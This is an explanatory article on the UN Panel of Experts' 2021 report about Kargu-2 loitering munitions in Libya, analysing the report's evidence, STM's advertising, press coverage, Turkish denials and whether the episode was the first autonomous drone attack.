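# The UN report on Kargu-2 drones in Libya and the dispute over the first autonomous drone attack

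## What is the Kargu-2, and how did it come to be used in Libya?

The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya*, published in March 2021, stated that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating fighters in the Libyan civil war in 2020. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone with four rotors that carries an explosive charge and dives into its target. Two months after the report came out, the press presented the episode as possibly the first time a machine had attacked people autonomously. The manufacturer STM, Turkish officials and some analysts disputed that interpretation.

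### The war for Tripoli

On 4 April 2019, a coalition led by Khalifa Haftar, a commander whose power lay in eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord. The government forces were a patchwork of armed groups. By the end of that year, the Panel found, the fighting had reached a stalemate. Haftar's forces held the roads into Tripoli and dominated the air over most of the country with jets, attack helicopters and Wing Loong II armed drones. The government forces held Tripoli and Misratah. They had some Bayraktar TB-2s, large remotely piloted drones from Turkey, but Haftar's forces could hit these at their airfields and easily shot them down in flight with the Pantsir S-1, an air defence system that the United Arab Emirates had supplied.

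On 27 November 2019 the Tripoli government signed a security and military cooperation agreement with Turkey. Turkish frigates soon took up positions off the western coast, and Turkey placed anti-aircraft missiles around the airports of Tripoli and Misratah. It then brought in weapons and military advisers under their protection. The Tripoli government's prime minister, Faiez Serraj, announced an offensive on 27 March 2020. His forces retook the western coast in April, drove Haftar's forces from the outskirts of Tripoli by early June, and by July had moved the front to the region of Sirte and Jufrah in central Libya. The disputed attacks took place while Haftar's forces were retreating.

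The Turkish deliveries broke an arms embargo. In 2011 the Security Council had ordered all states to prevent the supply of weapons to Libya. The Panel monitors that embargo and the other sanctions on the country and reports to the Council. Its report, signed by six experts, judged the embargo "totally ineffective". Under this mandate, the Panel is mainly concerned with who sent a weapon such as the Kargu-2. How the drone's software picks a target is a side issue for sanctions inspectors, which matters when interpreting what they wrote about it.

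The Panel included the Kargu-2 in its list of illegal transfers to the government forces and held Turkey responsible. It dated the entry 27 May 2020, when it identified the drone. The Panel named the ships that carried the Turkish howitzers and anti-aircraft guns on the list, but none for the Kargu-2. Turkey either did not answer the experts' enquiries about arms supplies or answered them without detail. The drone was still new. Turkish forces had used it for roughly a year, and STM was preparing to deliver more than 500 to them, according to STM's company news item *AA Tours State of the Art Turkish UAV Maker* (June 2020).

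### What would make the drone an autonomous weapon

The Kargu-2 is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that circles an area until it finds a target or an operator assigns it one, then dives on the target and explodes. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), the academics Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts survey 24 of these weapons and report that makers advertise most of them as needing an operator's approval for each strike.

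An autonomous weapon needs no such approval. In an August 2021 statement, reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) described it as a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once someone has activated it. The weapon applies force when its surroundings match a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target, so the user does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. Diplomats use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, but have never agreed on what it covers.

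A drone can do several things on its own without meeting the Red Cross definition. It can fly to an area by satellite navigation. It can also track a target that a person has marked in the video, keeping it in view and steering towards it even if it moves. In both cases, a person has decided what to attack. The definition applies only when the drone itself selects the target and attacks it. Sales literature calls all of these abilities "autonomous", which is the source of a good part of the dispute over Libya.

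The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition whose development began in the 1980s, selects targets in a simple way. It flies to a set area, searches for radio frequencies that its users have specified in advance, and can home in on a matching radar without immediate supervision (Watts and Bode, 2023, *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*). A Kargu-2 that selected its own targets with its camera would have to identify them from images, and people and trucks are much harder to specify than a radar frequency.

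### The drone and its equipment

STM first showed the Kargu-2 at a defence fair in 2017. Army Recognition's *Expodefensa 2017* (2017) listed a flight time of ten minutes, a range of 5 km and "autonomous or manual modes". The best record of what STM was offering around the time of the Libyan campaign is sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020), a reprint of the company's product text from November of that year. The table compares its figures with those for 2026, which come from STM's product page and brochure, both titled *KARGU*.

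| | sUAS News, November 2020 | STM, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size unfolded | 60 × 60 × 43 cm | 71 × 71 × 41 cm, without propellers |
| Weight | 7.06 kg | 7.7 kg with payload |
| Range | 5 km | 6.5 km, or 10 km with an external antenna |
| Time in the air | 30 minutes | up to 30 minutes |
| Speed | 72 km/h at most | 72 km/h cruising, 150 km/h in the attack |
| Camera | 10× optical zoom, day and night use | 10× optical zoom, plus infrared |
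| Calling off an attack | abort in flight, emergency self-destruction | abort and return home |

One soldier can carry and operate the system. According to a 2024 brochure from STM, the ground station is a tablet with a 10.1-inch touch screen and a joystick, connected to the drone by an encrypted radio link. The operator uses this link to watch the drone's video and send it commands. The same brochure describes the warhead as a 1.4 kg charge that throws out 840 fragments of 4 mm each, meant for use against people and unprotected equipment. The charge that government forces had in 2020 may have differed somewhat. Watts and Bode also list an anti-armour warhead and a thermobaric one, which kills by heat and blast.

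The range in these tables is how far the radio link reaches; STM's 2021 brochure *Tactical Mini UAV Systems* lists it as "communication range". A drone that flies for half an hour at 72 km/h covers about 36 km, several times farther than the link reaches. An army that could do without the link would therefore gain distance as well as protection from jamming.

The Kargu has sold well since the Libyan war. More than ten countries were using the anti-personnel version by May 2025, according to Army Recognition's *Turkish company STM exports first Kargu kamikaze drone equipped with new warhead* (2025). Janes reports a first contract with an unnamed European NATO country.

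### An attack with an operator, and one without

Turkish Minute, summarising a June 2020 *Forbes* article, describes direct control by an operator as the drone's standard mode. STM's descriptions suggest that such an attack runs roughly as follows. A soldier unfolds the rotors and orders take-off from a handheld unit, as in the Azerbaijani exercise video described in *Kargu loitering munition used in Azerbaijan exercise* (Binnie, 2024). The drone flies to the area and sends its camera picture over the data link to the tablet, where the operator searches it. Object classification software, trained on images to label what a camera sees, can help by marking a shape as a vehicle or a person.

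The operator then decides which of these things to attack, if any, and sends the command over the link. The tracking software keeps the target in view and steers the dive, and a fuse sets off the charge. The operator can still call off the attack until shortly before the charge goes off. In this mode the software assists the operator, who cannot pick a target without a working link.

"Autonomous mode" could mean two different procedures. Bode and Watts report that STM advertised one of them in a promotional film of April 2018, as the ability to "autonomously fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates". The operator enters a position, and the drone flies there and strikes. The attack can continue if the link fails after launch, but a person has still chosen the point on the map, much as with an ordinary guided missile. This procedure is of little use against moving trucks, since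 they will have left the spot by the time the drone arrives.

In the other procedure, the drone searches for a target itself. The operator sets an area and a type of target, launches the drone and does not have to watch. The onboard software, trained on images, labels each object in the camera frame and scores how well the label fits. If the label is "vehicle", for example, and the score passes a threshold, the tracking software takes over and the drone dives. Object classification thus replaces the operator's choice of target. The attack does not need the data link, so jamming the link does not stop it. Jamming also disables the abort function, because no command can reach the drone. A Kargu-2 used this way would be an autonomous weapon by the Red Cross definition.

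### What STM advertised before the report, and what it advertised afterwards

STM did claim that the drone had the components for such a search. The company's description, which sUAS News reprinted, lists autonomous and manual modes, "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform", and real-time "object tracking, detection and classification". Another version, which the journalist James Vincent quoted in an article that Rešlová reprints, gives the targets as "vehicle, person etc." STM did not say in either passage that the drone decides by itself which vehicle or person to hit, but a buyer could easily read them that way, and STM may not have minded.

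Films of the Kargu-2 also leave unclear how much of an attack the drone controls. In a 2018 film, Bode and Watts write, the drone appears to identify a parked pick-up truck by "real time target detection" and then strikes it. The film does not show whether someone had approved the target. In a later film, from August 2020, an operator reportedly selected the target and started the attack, leaving only the dive to the drone.

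There is little evidence for the claim about facial recognition. In Daily Sabah's *Domestically-developed kamikaze drones to join Turkish army's inventory as of 2020* (2019), STM's head, Murat İkinci, says that all the drones in a squadron had artificial intelligence and facial recognition. He also gives their range as 15 km, three times the figure in the company's own product text. The later report in Turkish Minute relies on the same source, İkinci's remarks to the newspaper *Hürriyet*. Watts and Bode write more cautiously that STM was "reportedly developing" such software.

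STM was more precise about swarms, groups of drones that coordinate among themselves. In June 2020 it wrote that Kargus had been flying in exercises in groups of up to 20 since the previous year, but that the Turkish forces would have to wait about another 12 to 18 months for full swarming abilities. The wait depended on a project called KERKES, which STM later described as a way for drones to carry out missions without satellite navigation or radio contact. So during Haftar's retreat the company was still working on operation without a radio link, at least for swarms and in places where satellite signals also fail. This is some evidence against the idea that mature drones of that kind were flying over Libya, but it doesn't rule it out, because a single drone with a good satellite signal doesn't need KERKES to keep flying after it loses contact with its operator.

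STM changed its advertising after the UN report. Its 2021 brochure used the word "autonomous" only for the Kargu's navigation and described the strike as "fully performed by the operator". The Kargu's entry no longer mentioned the two modes or machine learning. Bode and Watts think STM most likely changed only the language, not the drone, probably because of the report and the press coverage. The timing mostly supports them, but one edit came months before the Panel published its report. STM called the product an "Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone" in June 2020, and by November the name in the reprinted text was "Rotary Wing Attack Drone".

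The revision was also incomplete. The 2021 brochure still listed an "Automatic Target Recognition System" among the Kargu's features. A few pages later, STM offered a radio-seeking sensor for the same drone with "Automatic Target Selection Capability", which is hard to reconcile with the operator performing the entire strike. The sensor homes in on transmitters, not people, and STM's 2026 product page still describes the sensor's integration as under development, so it is probably irrelevant to the events in Libya. The page keeps the sentence about the operator but again mentions deep learning and object classification, now under the heading of swarms.

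Nearly everything the public knows about the drone's abilities comes from STM, the company that sells it. Bode and Watts, writing on the ICRC's blog (2023), used the Kargu-2 as their example of how such information tends to serve commercial agendas. In 2020 STM had an interest in making the drone sound as autonomous as possible, but from the summer of 2021 its interest was in playing down that autonomy.

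## What does the UN report say, and what evidence does it give?

All the later coverage of the Kargu-2 in Libya goes back to two sentences in paragraph 63 of a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya. They appear under the heading "Impact on conflict dynamics" (paragraphs 60 to 65). To illustrate the effects of breaches of the arms embargo, the Panel described there how Turkish weapons had changed the course of the war. This part of the report recounts a campaign and does not investigate a particular attack. The Security Council published the report as one of its documents, but the Panel's six experts wrote it, and it is not a statement by the Council.

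### The two sentences in paragraph 63

According to the Panel, the government forces broke out of Tripoli with the help of Turkish howitzers and rocket launchers, and supply convoys and retreating fighters "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged". It attributed these attacks to "unmanned combat aerial vehicles", meaning piloted drones such as the Bayraktar TB-2, or to "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and "other loitering munitions".

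Because of the "or", a piloted drone may have carried out any given attack in this pursuit. But the Panel did think that both kinds of weapon were in action, since it wrote in paragraph 64 that the retreating units suffered continual harassment from the armed drones "and" the lethal autonomous weapons systems. It did not say which of them attacked what, or how often.

The phrase "remotely engaged", which sceptics might also cite, is probably not good evidence that an operator was in control. A few lines later the Panel used "remote air attacks" and "remote air technology" as general terms for the new threat from the air, so "remotely" may mean only "from a distance".

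In the second sentence, the Panel wrote that these autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets" without needing a data link between operator and munition, which it called "in effect" a true "fire, forget and find" capability. The sentence describes how someone had set up the weapons and does not report an observed attack. A drone that can attack without a data link may still have one, and its operator may still be using it. But "were programmed" refers to weapons in Libya rather than to the drone's general capabilities, so if the sentence is accurate, someone had prepared these weapons to attack without a link.

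Even that would not show who chose the targets, because a Kargu-2 that flies to coordinates its operator has entered doesn't need a link either. Only the word "find" suggests that the weapon was to search for a target itself. The Panel added it to "fire and forget", the usual military expression for a missile that needs no guidance after launch. The official French translation of the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) report omits "find" and describes the weapons as "réellement en mode d'autoguidage automatique" (truly in an automatic homing mode). The translator's choice is not evidence of what the experts meant, but without "find", the description would also fit an ordinary homing missile.

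It is also unclear which weapons the sentence covers. Its subject is "the lethal autonomous weapons systems", and the Panel gave the Kargu-2 only as an example in the sentence before. The phrase "and other loitering munitions" can mean that the Panel counted loitering munitions in general among these systems. It had identified at least two more types in Libya. It listed the Israeli Harpy, dated 6 April 2020, among the transfers to the government forces, and the Polish Warmate, dated 14 April, in a table of weapons whose suppliers and users it had not identified. The Harpy homes in on radar signals without an operator's help, so the sentence about programming could be true of the Harpy even if a soldier had steered every Kargu-2 into its target. The Panel named the Kargu-2, so it can hardly have had only the Harpy in mind, but it made one statement about weapons that work in quite different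 ways.

The Panel's labels don't make clear what kind of weapon the Kargu-2 was. In its list of transfers and in the title of annex 30, the Panel called it a "loitering munition", the same label it gave the Harpy. Its list of abbreviations has separate entries for "LAWS" and "Loitering Munition" but defines neither. The Panel used the more dramatic term, "lethal autonomous weapons systems", when narrating the campaign, so it may not have intended the term as a considered technical classification.

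### No deaths, and a misread phrase

The Panel did not attribute any deaths to the Kargu-2. Soon after the story broke, the American public radio station WRVO (2021) noted that the report "does not say explicitly that the LAWS killed anyone". The offensive also used artillery, rockets and piloted drones, and the Panel did not specify how many of Haftar's losses each weapon caused.

Some readers nevertheless took paragraph 64 to report casualties among Haftar's forces. In his June 2021 article for The Verge, which Rešlová reprints, James Vincent misread the paragraph and wrote that these forces "suffered significant casualties" as a result of harassment by drones and autonomous weapons. He was otherwise careful, and noted that the Panel had not said outright that autonomous machines killed people.

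The casualties in this passage are air defence systems. The Panel had just written that the armed drones and autonomous weapons were a highly effective combination against the Pantsir S-1, which had protected Haftar's troops from air attack. The next sentence begins "These suffered significant casualties" and continues "even when used in a passive electro-optical role". In that role, a Pantsir crew searches the sky with cameras instead of radar, which the Panel says was done to avoid jamming by the government forces. The description cannot apply to retreating fighters, so "These" must refer to the Pantsirs.

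The UN's translators made the same mistake as The Verge. In the Panel's French text, Haftar's forces lose "un grand nombre de combattants", a large number of fighters. To make the sentence work, the translators had to add a second subject, "ces systèmes" (these systems), for the part about cameras. The English original has only one subject for both halves. Members of Pantsir crews may well have died when their systems were hit, but the Panel gave no figure for them and did not say which weapon destroyed which system.

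### When did the pursuit take place?

Accounts usually date the attacks to March 2020. Vincent, for example, wrote of an offensive near Tripoli in that month. The date comes from the beginning of paragraph 63, where the Panel reported that the prime minister had announced the offensive on 27 March, with only four days of the month left. Later in the paragraph, the Panel described the breakout from Tripoli and the pursuit of the retreating forces, and it introduced the pursuit with "subsequently".

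The Panel could have been referring to any of several retreats. Haftar's forces lost the coastal towns of Sabratah and Surman in mid-April. They withdrew from the Watiyah airbase on 18 May and lost Tarhunah, south-east of Tripoli, in early June. The Panel did not connect the Kargu-2 with any of these places.

Table 4 of the report, which lists transfers to the government forces, gives 27 May 2020 as the date for the Kargu-2. The column is headed "Date identified", and a weapon could be in use for some time before the Panel identified it. For example, paragraph 63 says the Turkish T-122 Sakarya rocket launcher supported the breakout from Tripoli, which was over by early June, but the table dates it to 18 July, about six weeks later. The Kargu-2 may likewise have arrived well before 27 May, so the attacks did not necessarily come at the very end of the campaign around Tripoli. The report only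 allows them to be dated to spring or early summer 2020.

### The sources behind the claim

The Panel attached a single general source note, footnote 43, to the heading of this part. In it the Panel listed:

- confidential military sources
- reporting by the UN mission in Libya
- a policy brief from the PRIO Cyprus Centre, a research institute
- its own continuing analysis
- an article from the Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington
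- commentary on social media

The Panel wrote in paragraph 65 that Turkish technology had "turned the tide", and the two think-tank pieces both have "turning the tide" in their titles, so the Panel may have taken some of its narrative from them. The note covers all six paragraphs, so a reader can't tell whether the sentence about programming came from an officer who had prepared the drones for launch, which would be valuable evidence, or from a Twitter post.

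Two other statements in paragraph 63 have their own footnotes. The Panel cited a news article for the announcement of the offensive, and a "confidential source" for its statement that a Turkish jamming system, the Koral, had disabled the drones of Haftar's forces. It gave no separate source for the sentence about programming, which comes just before the one about the Koral.

Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* says that a footnote attributed the Kargu-2 claim to one confidential source, but that footnote belongs to the statement about jamming. The Kargu-2 claim may also rest on one or more confidential sources, but the Panel did not say. The article's headline presents the attack as fact, while its first sentence says only that a drone in fully autonomous mode "may have attacked" the retreating forces.

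For the Kargu-2, the Panel referred readers to annex 30, a single page titled "Infographic for STM Kargu-2 loitering munition". The Panel explained that such infographics contain the details and evidence of the major violations, and the violation here was Turkey's delivery of the drone. An expert can recognise a drone in pictures by its shape and parts, so pictures can be good evidence of a delivery. But they reveal little about how the drone chose a target, since a Kargu-2 looks the same in either mode. Having the drone itself might not be enough either. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that even examining a weapon's insides won't always make clear what it can do.

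In Table 4 the Panel often noted how it knew about a transfer. It cited satellite images for the Hawk anti-aircraft missiles and confidential sources for Turkish F-16 fighters. It left the space beside the Kargu-2 empty and published no confidence level for that weapon. A few rows higher, it gave a confidence level above 80 per cent, based on images of wreckage, for the TAI Anka, a much larger Turkish drone. That remark is easy to connect with the wrong weapon, but the layout of the French version makes clear that it refers to the Anka.

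The Panel documented other incidents far more thoroughly. When it reported that the cargo ship *Bana* had carried Turkish howitzers to Tripoli, it had written testimony from three crew members, photographs of the guns on board and a fuel receipt from the port. For the air strike on the Tripoli military academy on 4 January 2020, it gave the date, a death toll of 30 and a legal assessment. The annex on the strike contains a Libyan Defence Ministry report that identified the missile from fragments at the site. The passage on the Kargu-2 gives no date or place for an attack, cites no witness and links no wreckage to a particular target.

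The Panel also acknowledged the limits of its evidence. On 3 June 2020, during the same retreat, an attack in Qasr Bin Ghashir, south of Tripoli, killed 17 civilians. The Panel's images proved that there had been heavy explosive attacks in the area, but it wrote that they were not sharp enough to identify the type or origin of the weapons. Since the Panel couldn't tell from images what kind of weapon had hit a town, it would have needed other evidence to establish how a small drone had selected a truck.

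### The standard of proof

The Panel stated that it had maintained "the highest achievable standard of proof" and relied on corroborated evidence. According to Annex 3, the experts preferred verified documents, concrete evidence and their own on-site observations. Where they couldn't inspect something, they looked for several independent sources. They accepted social media as evidence only if other independent or technical sources confirmed it. If they disagreed about the text, five of the six had to support it. These rules are sensible, but "highest achievable" is not a fixed threshold, because what the experts could achieve depended on the case.

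Annex 3 also contains a much stricter standard, "beyond a reasonable doubt", but it is in an appendix on violations of humanitarian law and human rights and does not apply to the Kargu-2 account. For attacks with explosives on civilians, the appendix required at least three kinds of source, such as two eyewitnesses, an independent investigation and technical evidence like images of the damage. Paragraph 63 is about attacks on fighters and their supply convoys, and the Panel accused nobody of breaking the laws of war in that pursuit. Even in the appendix the standard is not entirely clear, because the same paragraph also uses the phrase "reasonable grounds to believe", which is normally a much lower standard.

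The pandemic made it difficult for the experts to travel, and the only visit to Libya they mention was in late November 2020, months after the retreat. The contact person for Haftar's army answered none of their letters. Turkey, which could have explained how its drones worked, was hardly more forthcoming. The experts may still have spoken in confidence to people on either side. The Panel kept some evidence in secure UN archives to protect its sources, so it may have had an unpublished source for the sentence about programming, but outsiders cannot check this.

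How much trust the sentence about programming deserves depends partly on how carefully the Panel chose its words. Elsewhere, the Panel usually stated how certain it was. It thought it "almost certain" that some Libyan payments to a Turkish arms company were for military equipment, and it called Turkey's responsibility for a delivery of Iranian-made missiles "highly probable". In paragraph 63, where the sentence about programming appears, it wrote that Anka drones were "probably" gathering intelligence for the government forces. The sentence about programming has no such qualification. The experts may have been sure of it, but more likely they did not treat it as a finding whose certainty they needed to state, because the embargo violation consisted only of the delivery.

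## Did the drones choose their own targets, and would that have been a first?

### From the report to the headlines

For about two months after the UN report came out, the press ignored what the Panel had written about the Kargu-2. According to Aviation Week, that changed with *Was a flying killer robot used in Libya? Quite possibly* (2021), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher who studies drone warfare.

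Kallenborn wrote that the drone "may have" hunted down retreating soldiers and that, "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", this would probably be the first known killing with an autonomous weapon based on artificial intelligence. But his opening sentence, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 121*, calls the Kargu-2 a "Turkish-made autonomous weapon" without qualification. By the Red Cross definition, it is one only when it selects its targets itself.

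At about the same time, New Scientist published an article by David Hambling headlined "Drones may have attacked humans fully autonomously for the first time". In The Verge's *Have autonomous robots started killing in war?*, James Vincent credits New Scientist with bringing the story to the mainstream press. He says the magazine handled the caveats very carefully, but later reports left them out.

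On 29 May Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* opened with the sentence "A drone that can select and engage targets on its own attacked soldiers". Strictly, this says only that the drone had that ability and that it attacked, which would be true even if an operator had steered it, but few readers are likely to have taken it that way. The next sentence adds a caveat, beginning "If confirmed". Axios also read the UN Panel as implying that soldiers probably died, but the Panel attributed no deaths to the drone.

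NPR, the American public radio network, attributed the claim in its headline, "A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own Was Used In Combat", to the UN. The article, which WRVO also carried, quoted two sceptics and concluded that the incident "may or may not" have been the first battlefield killing by an autonomous drone. The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) hedged the claim in both its headline and its first sentence. But both outlets described a single event. The Times wrote of "a military drone" in "a battle", and NPR of a "skirmish" in March 2020, while the Panel had written about several kinds of weapon over a campaign that lasted months.

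Other outlets dropped the "may", as in CNET's headline, which Slashdot reproduced in *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own*. The accompanying summary quotes the Panel as writing that retreating forces were "hunted down and remotely engaged by lethal autonomous weapons systems", but it omits the words "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or" from the middle of that phrase. Without them, readers cannot tell that piloted drones may have carried out the attacks.

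Some writers added details to the Panel's account. Military Africa (2021) reported that a Kargu-2 had dived on one of Haftar's soldiers and killed him as he tried to retreat. In a Washington Post article that July, *The U.S. says humans will always be in control of AI weapons*, De Vynck (2021) described dozens of small drones whose computers decided "on their own what looks like a target" before they dived on trucks and individual soldiers. He called this "a real scene". The Panel did not mention the retreating soldier, give a number of drones or describe any individual attack.

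Retellings have since become even more definite. The introduction to The Signal's *Terminators*, an interview from May 2025, calls the operation "the first known case" of killer robots sent out to track, target and kill people. It places the events in Tripoli on 27 March 2020, the day the prime minister announced the offensive, although the pursuit came later. None of these retellings adds evidence to the Panel's two sentences.

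### Did an operator let the drone choose?

Kallenborn thought only the drone's presence in the conflict was clear. He did not know whether its operators had allowed it to select targets, or whether it had harmed anyone while acting autonomously, but he told The New York Times that the report "heavily implies, but does not state" that it had. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), he took it as known that the weapon could operate autonomously against humans, and saw the only question as whether one operator had decided to use it that way.

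Kallenborn's inference is reasonable if he is right about the capability. The Panel had little reason to mention that the weapons could attack without a data link if soldiers had always used the link, and one operator on one day would have been enough for an autonomous attack to have happened. But Kallenborn treated the capability as known mainly because of STM's advertising, which STM has since contradicted. It is therefore still unclear whether the Kargu-2 had a working mode for attacking without a data link in 2020, and whether anyone used it.

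The circumstances of the pursuit fit either answer. A convoy in retreat soon gets out of radio range, which is a reason to let the drone search alone. Jamming of the drones' radio links by Haftar's retreating forces would be another reason, but the Panel mentions jamming only by the government side in its account of the pursuit.

Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, was more sceptical than Kallenborn. He told The Verge that the Kargu-2 was "open to being used in an autonomous way", but that "we don't necessarily know if it was". The two men disagreed less than the press made it seem. Both believed the drone could attack autonomously, and both said outsiders did not know whether it had. Kallenborn seems to have trusted that the Panel's experts knew more than they wrote, while McDonald relied only on what they had written.

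McDonald also pointed out on Twitter that long-range missiles and howitzers took part in the same fighting, so it is hard to attribute casualties to any one system. This is a strong objection to the claim that an autonomous drone killed people, but it doesn't bear on how the drones found their targets. A Kargu-2 could have picked out a truck by itself and missed, or killed someone while under an operator's control.

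### The Turkish denials

STM did not respond to the New York Times, but its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, spoke to Nikkei Asia. According to a summary in EurAsian Times, he said that an attack depended on "a manual operator pressing a button" and that the operator could cancel it at any time before the strike. He said STM used autonomous technology only for navigation and for "differentiating humans, animals, vehicles", and he said "we are not there yet" about any wider use.

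In this denial, Güleryüz conceded that the drone has software that tells humans from vehicles, which is the main component it would need to choose a target. He ruled out only the last step, in which the drone attacks because of the label, without a person pressing the button. An engineer could add that step with a fairly small change to the software, though making it reliable would be much harder.

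Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* treats two denials as one. Its headline is about what the drone can do, and its first sentence is about what the drone did in Libya. STM built the Kargu-2 and knows which modes it has. But the company probably knows only what the users told it about the attacks, unless its staff were there. Güleryüz is therefore well informed about the drone's capability, but he also had the most to lose commercially. EurAsian Times describes him as confident of exports, especially to Asia.

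He also uses the word "autonomous" loosely, and his assurances about human control are no more precise. In a July 2025 press release from STM, he advertised a Kargu with a radio-seeking sensor as "fully autonomous", but a few sentences later he described a field test in which the same drone dived on its target "under operator control". If STM's "fully autonomous" can include an operator, its 2020 advertisements are weaker evidence of an autonomous mode than they seem.

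Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said there was "no possibility" of an attack like the one in the news because the armed forces have an unambiguous procedure for giving the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. He added, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field," and said Turkey did not engage targets it could not identify with complete certainty.

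Demir was inferring what happened from what the rules require, but soldiers sometimes break rules, especially in a rout. His rules also bind only the Turkish forces, and the Panel described the pursuit as part of an offensive by the Libyan government's fighters. If Libyans launched the drones, Demir's assurance doesn't cover them. His remark on technology is more useful because it ran against his purpose. If he wanted to end the story, it would have been easier to say that the drone couldn't do it.

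The most specific denial comes from unnamed Turkish military sources cited in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'*. They said Kargu-2s had been used in Libya multiple times, but denied that anyone had allowed the drones to select and hit targets with artificial intelligence. They said the drones flew autonomously only as far as the target area, and operators on the ground then decided whether to strike.

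The first part of this is credible because Turkey had no interest in confirming that its drones were in a country under an arms embargo, and the Panel, which was investigating Turkey, had reached the same conclusion. The second part is what Turkey would want people to believe whether or not it was true. The sources were familiar with the operations and may well have known the truth, but readers cannot tell whether they had flown the drones or only read reports about them. Still, theirs is the only public account of who made the decision at the moment of attack, since the Panel wrote only about how the weapons had been set up.

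The denials don't agree with one another either. Demir said people control even the flight to the target, but Güleryüz and the military sources said the drone navigates autonomously. Demir considered the capability within reach, while Güleryüz said STM did not have it yet. These differences may only reflect loose wording in translated interviews. But the three were not working from a common technical description, and none of them published anything an outsider could check, such as a recording of an attack or a manual from 2020.

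On this evidence, operators seem somewhat more likely to have controlled the attacks, at least on most flights. Operator control was the drone's standard mode, and STM was still developing swarms that could work without radio contact. This is a judgement about usual practice, so it doesn't rule out the single operator in Kallenborn's question.

### Had other weapons already done this?

Ulrike Franke, a senior policy fellow at the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, asked on Twitter, "How is this the first time of anything?" She said loitering munitions had been on the battlefield for a while, most notably in Nagorno-Karabakh, where Armenia and Azerbaijan had fought. To her, the only new thing was that the UN report called these weapons "lethal autonomous weapon systems". She told The New York Times that several manufacturers claim their loitering munitions can act autonomously.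 She thought people should talk more about autonomy in weapons, but did not consider Libya a groundbreaking moment in that discussion.

Her example is slightly wrong, because the large war over Nagorno-Karabakh began in September 2020, after the retreat in western Libya. But Azerbaijan had already used loitering munitions in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2016, so her point is still correct.

The Israeli Harpy, which homes in on radar signals, is the best example of an autonomous weapon that predates the Kargu-2. Soldiers fire it from the ground into a target area, where it can stay in the air for up to nine hours. Air defence crews often switch their radars off because the signal gives away their position, but the Harpy can keep circling until they switch them on again. Its users do not choose which radar it attacks or when, so it meets the Red Cross definition. Its manufacturer, IAI, advertises it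 as "an autonomous weapon for all weather".

The Harpy does not refute every claim of a first in Libya, because it searches for equipment rather than people, even if the crew beside a radar may die in the strike. It also could not have found a Pantsir whose crew had switched off the radar and was watching the sky with cameras. Yet the Panel wrote that the Pantsirs suffered losses even in that role. If loitering munitions caused any of those losses, they were of another type.

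For attacks on people, the better comparison is the landmine, which The Verge also makes. A mine explodes when someone steps on it, and nobody decides at that moment whether the person is a soldier. If a killer robot is any machine that targets combatants without human oversight, then mines are killer robots, and armies used them long before drones carried cameras. The Red Cross definition, read literally, also covers mines, whose "target profile" is a certain pressure on the ground. Many people will feel that such a definition misses something, because a drone moves around to search for targets while a mine stays where soldiers put it.

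McDonald said the matter remains unsettled because people disagree about whether loitering munitions are lethal autonomous weapons systems, as the line between automated and autonomous "has shifted over the decades". UNIDIR's commentary, which calls the drones "not quite killer robots, but also not quite dumb weapons", uses a strict definition of autonomy. It argues that if the Kargu-2 merely locked onto targets and tracked them, it belonged with heat-seeking missiles and air defence systems, which UNIDIR does not consider truly autonomous even when no human supervises them. The commentary guesses that the drones could recognise moving objects in video and perhaps tell people from cars and buildings, but probably could not set priorities among objectives or make decisions according to the laws of war.

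The Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon requires none of those higher abilities. A Kargu-2 that dived on the first shape it labelled "vehicle" would meet it.

Kallenborn answers the Harpy comparison by pointing to the risk of mistakes. He told The Verge that a child walking down the street won't have a high-powered radar in a backpack, but software that works from images might mistake the child for a soldier. He gave the New York Times the example of software mistaking a farmer with a rake for a soldier with a gun. He also cited a study in which changing a single pixel altered what a machine vision system recognised. The study shows how fragile such software can be, but researchers had to search for the pixel that would fool it, so the result doesn't measure how often a drone would err in real use. Kallenborn himself called that rate an open question.

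His argument is sound even without the pixel example, and Güleryüz's description strengthens it. Software that sorts what it sees into humans, animals and vehicles has no label for soldiers. If an operator told such a drone to attack humans, it would dive on the child without misclassifying anything. A radar-seeking weapon can also kill bystanders, but only those near a radar. This difference is a good reason to treat camera-based target selection as a separate step in the history of weapons, and Franke's examples don't show that anyone had taken that step before Libya.

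Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, suggested asking what these systems do and how they do it, instead of arguing over "slippery and political" definitions. Whether this was a "first" then becomes several questions with different answers.

| What counts as the new thing | Earlier examples | Was Libya a first? |
|---|---|---|
| A loitering munition in combat | Nagorno-Karabakh in 2016, among others | No |
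| A weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention | The Harpy for radars; landmines for people | No, even if the Kargu-2 chose its own targets |
| A weapon that selects people or vehicles from camera images, using trained software | None that Kallenborn, McDonald or Franke named | Possibly the first known use, if an operator switched on such a mode |
| A killing by a weapon of that kind | None that they named | Only if the drone chose a target and also killed someone |
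| A weapon that sets its own priorities and applies the laws of war | None | No, since the Kargu-2 probably could not do this |

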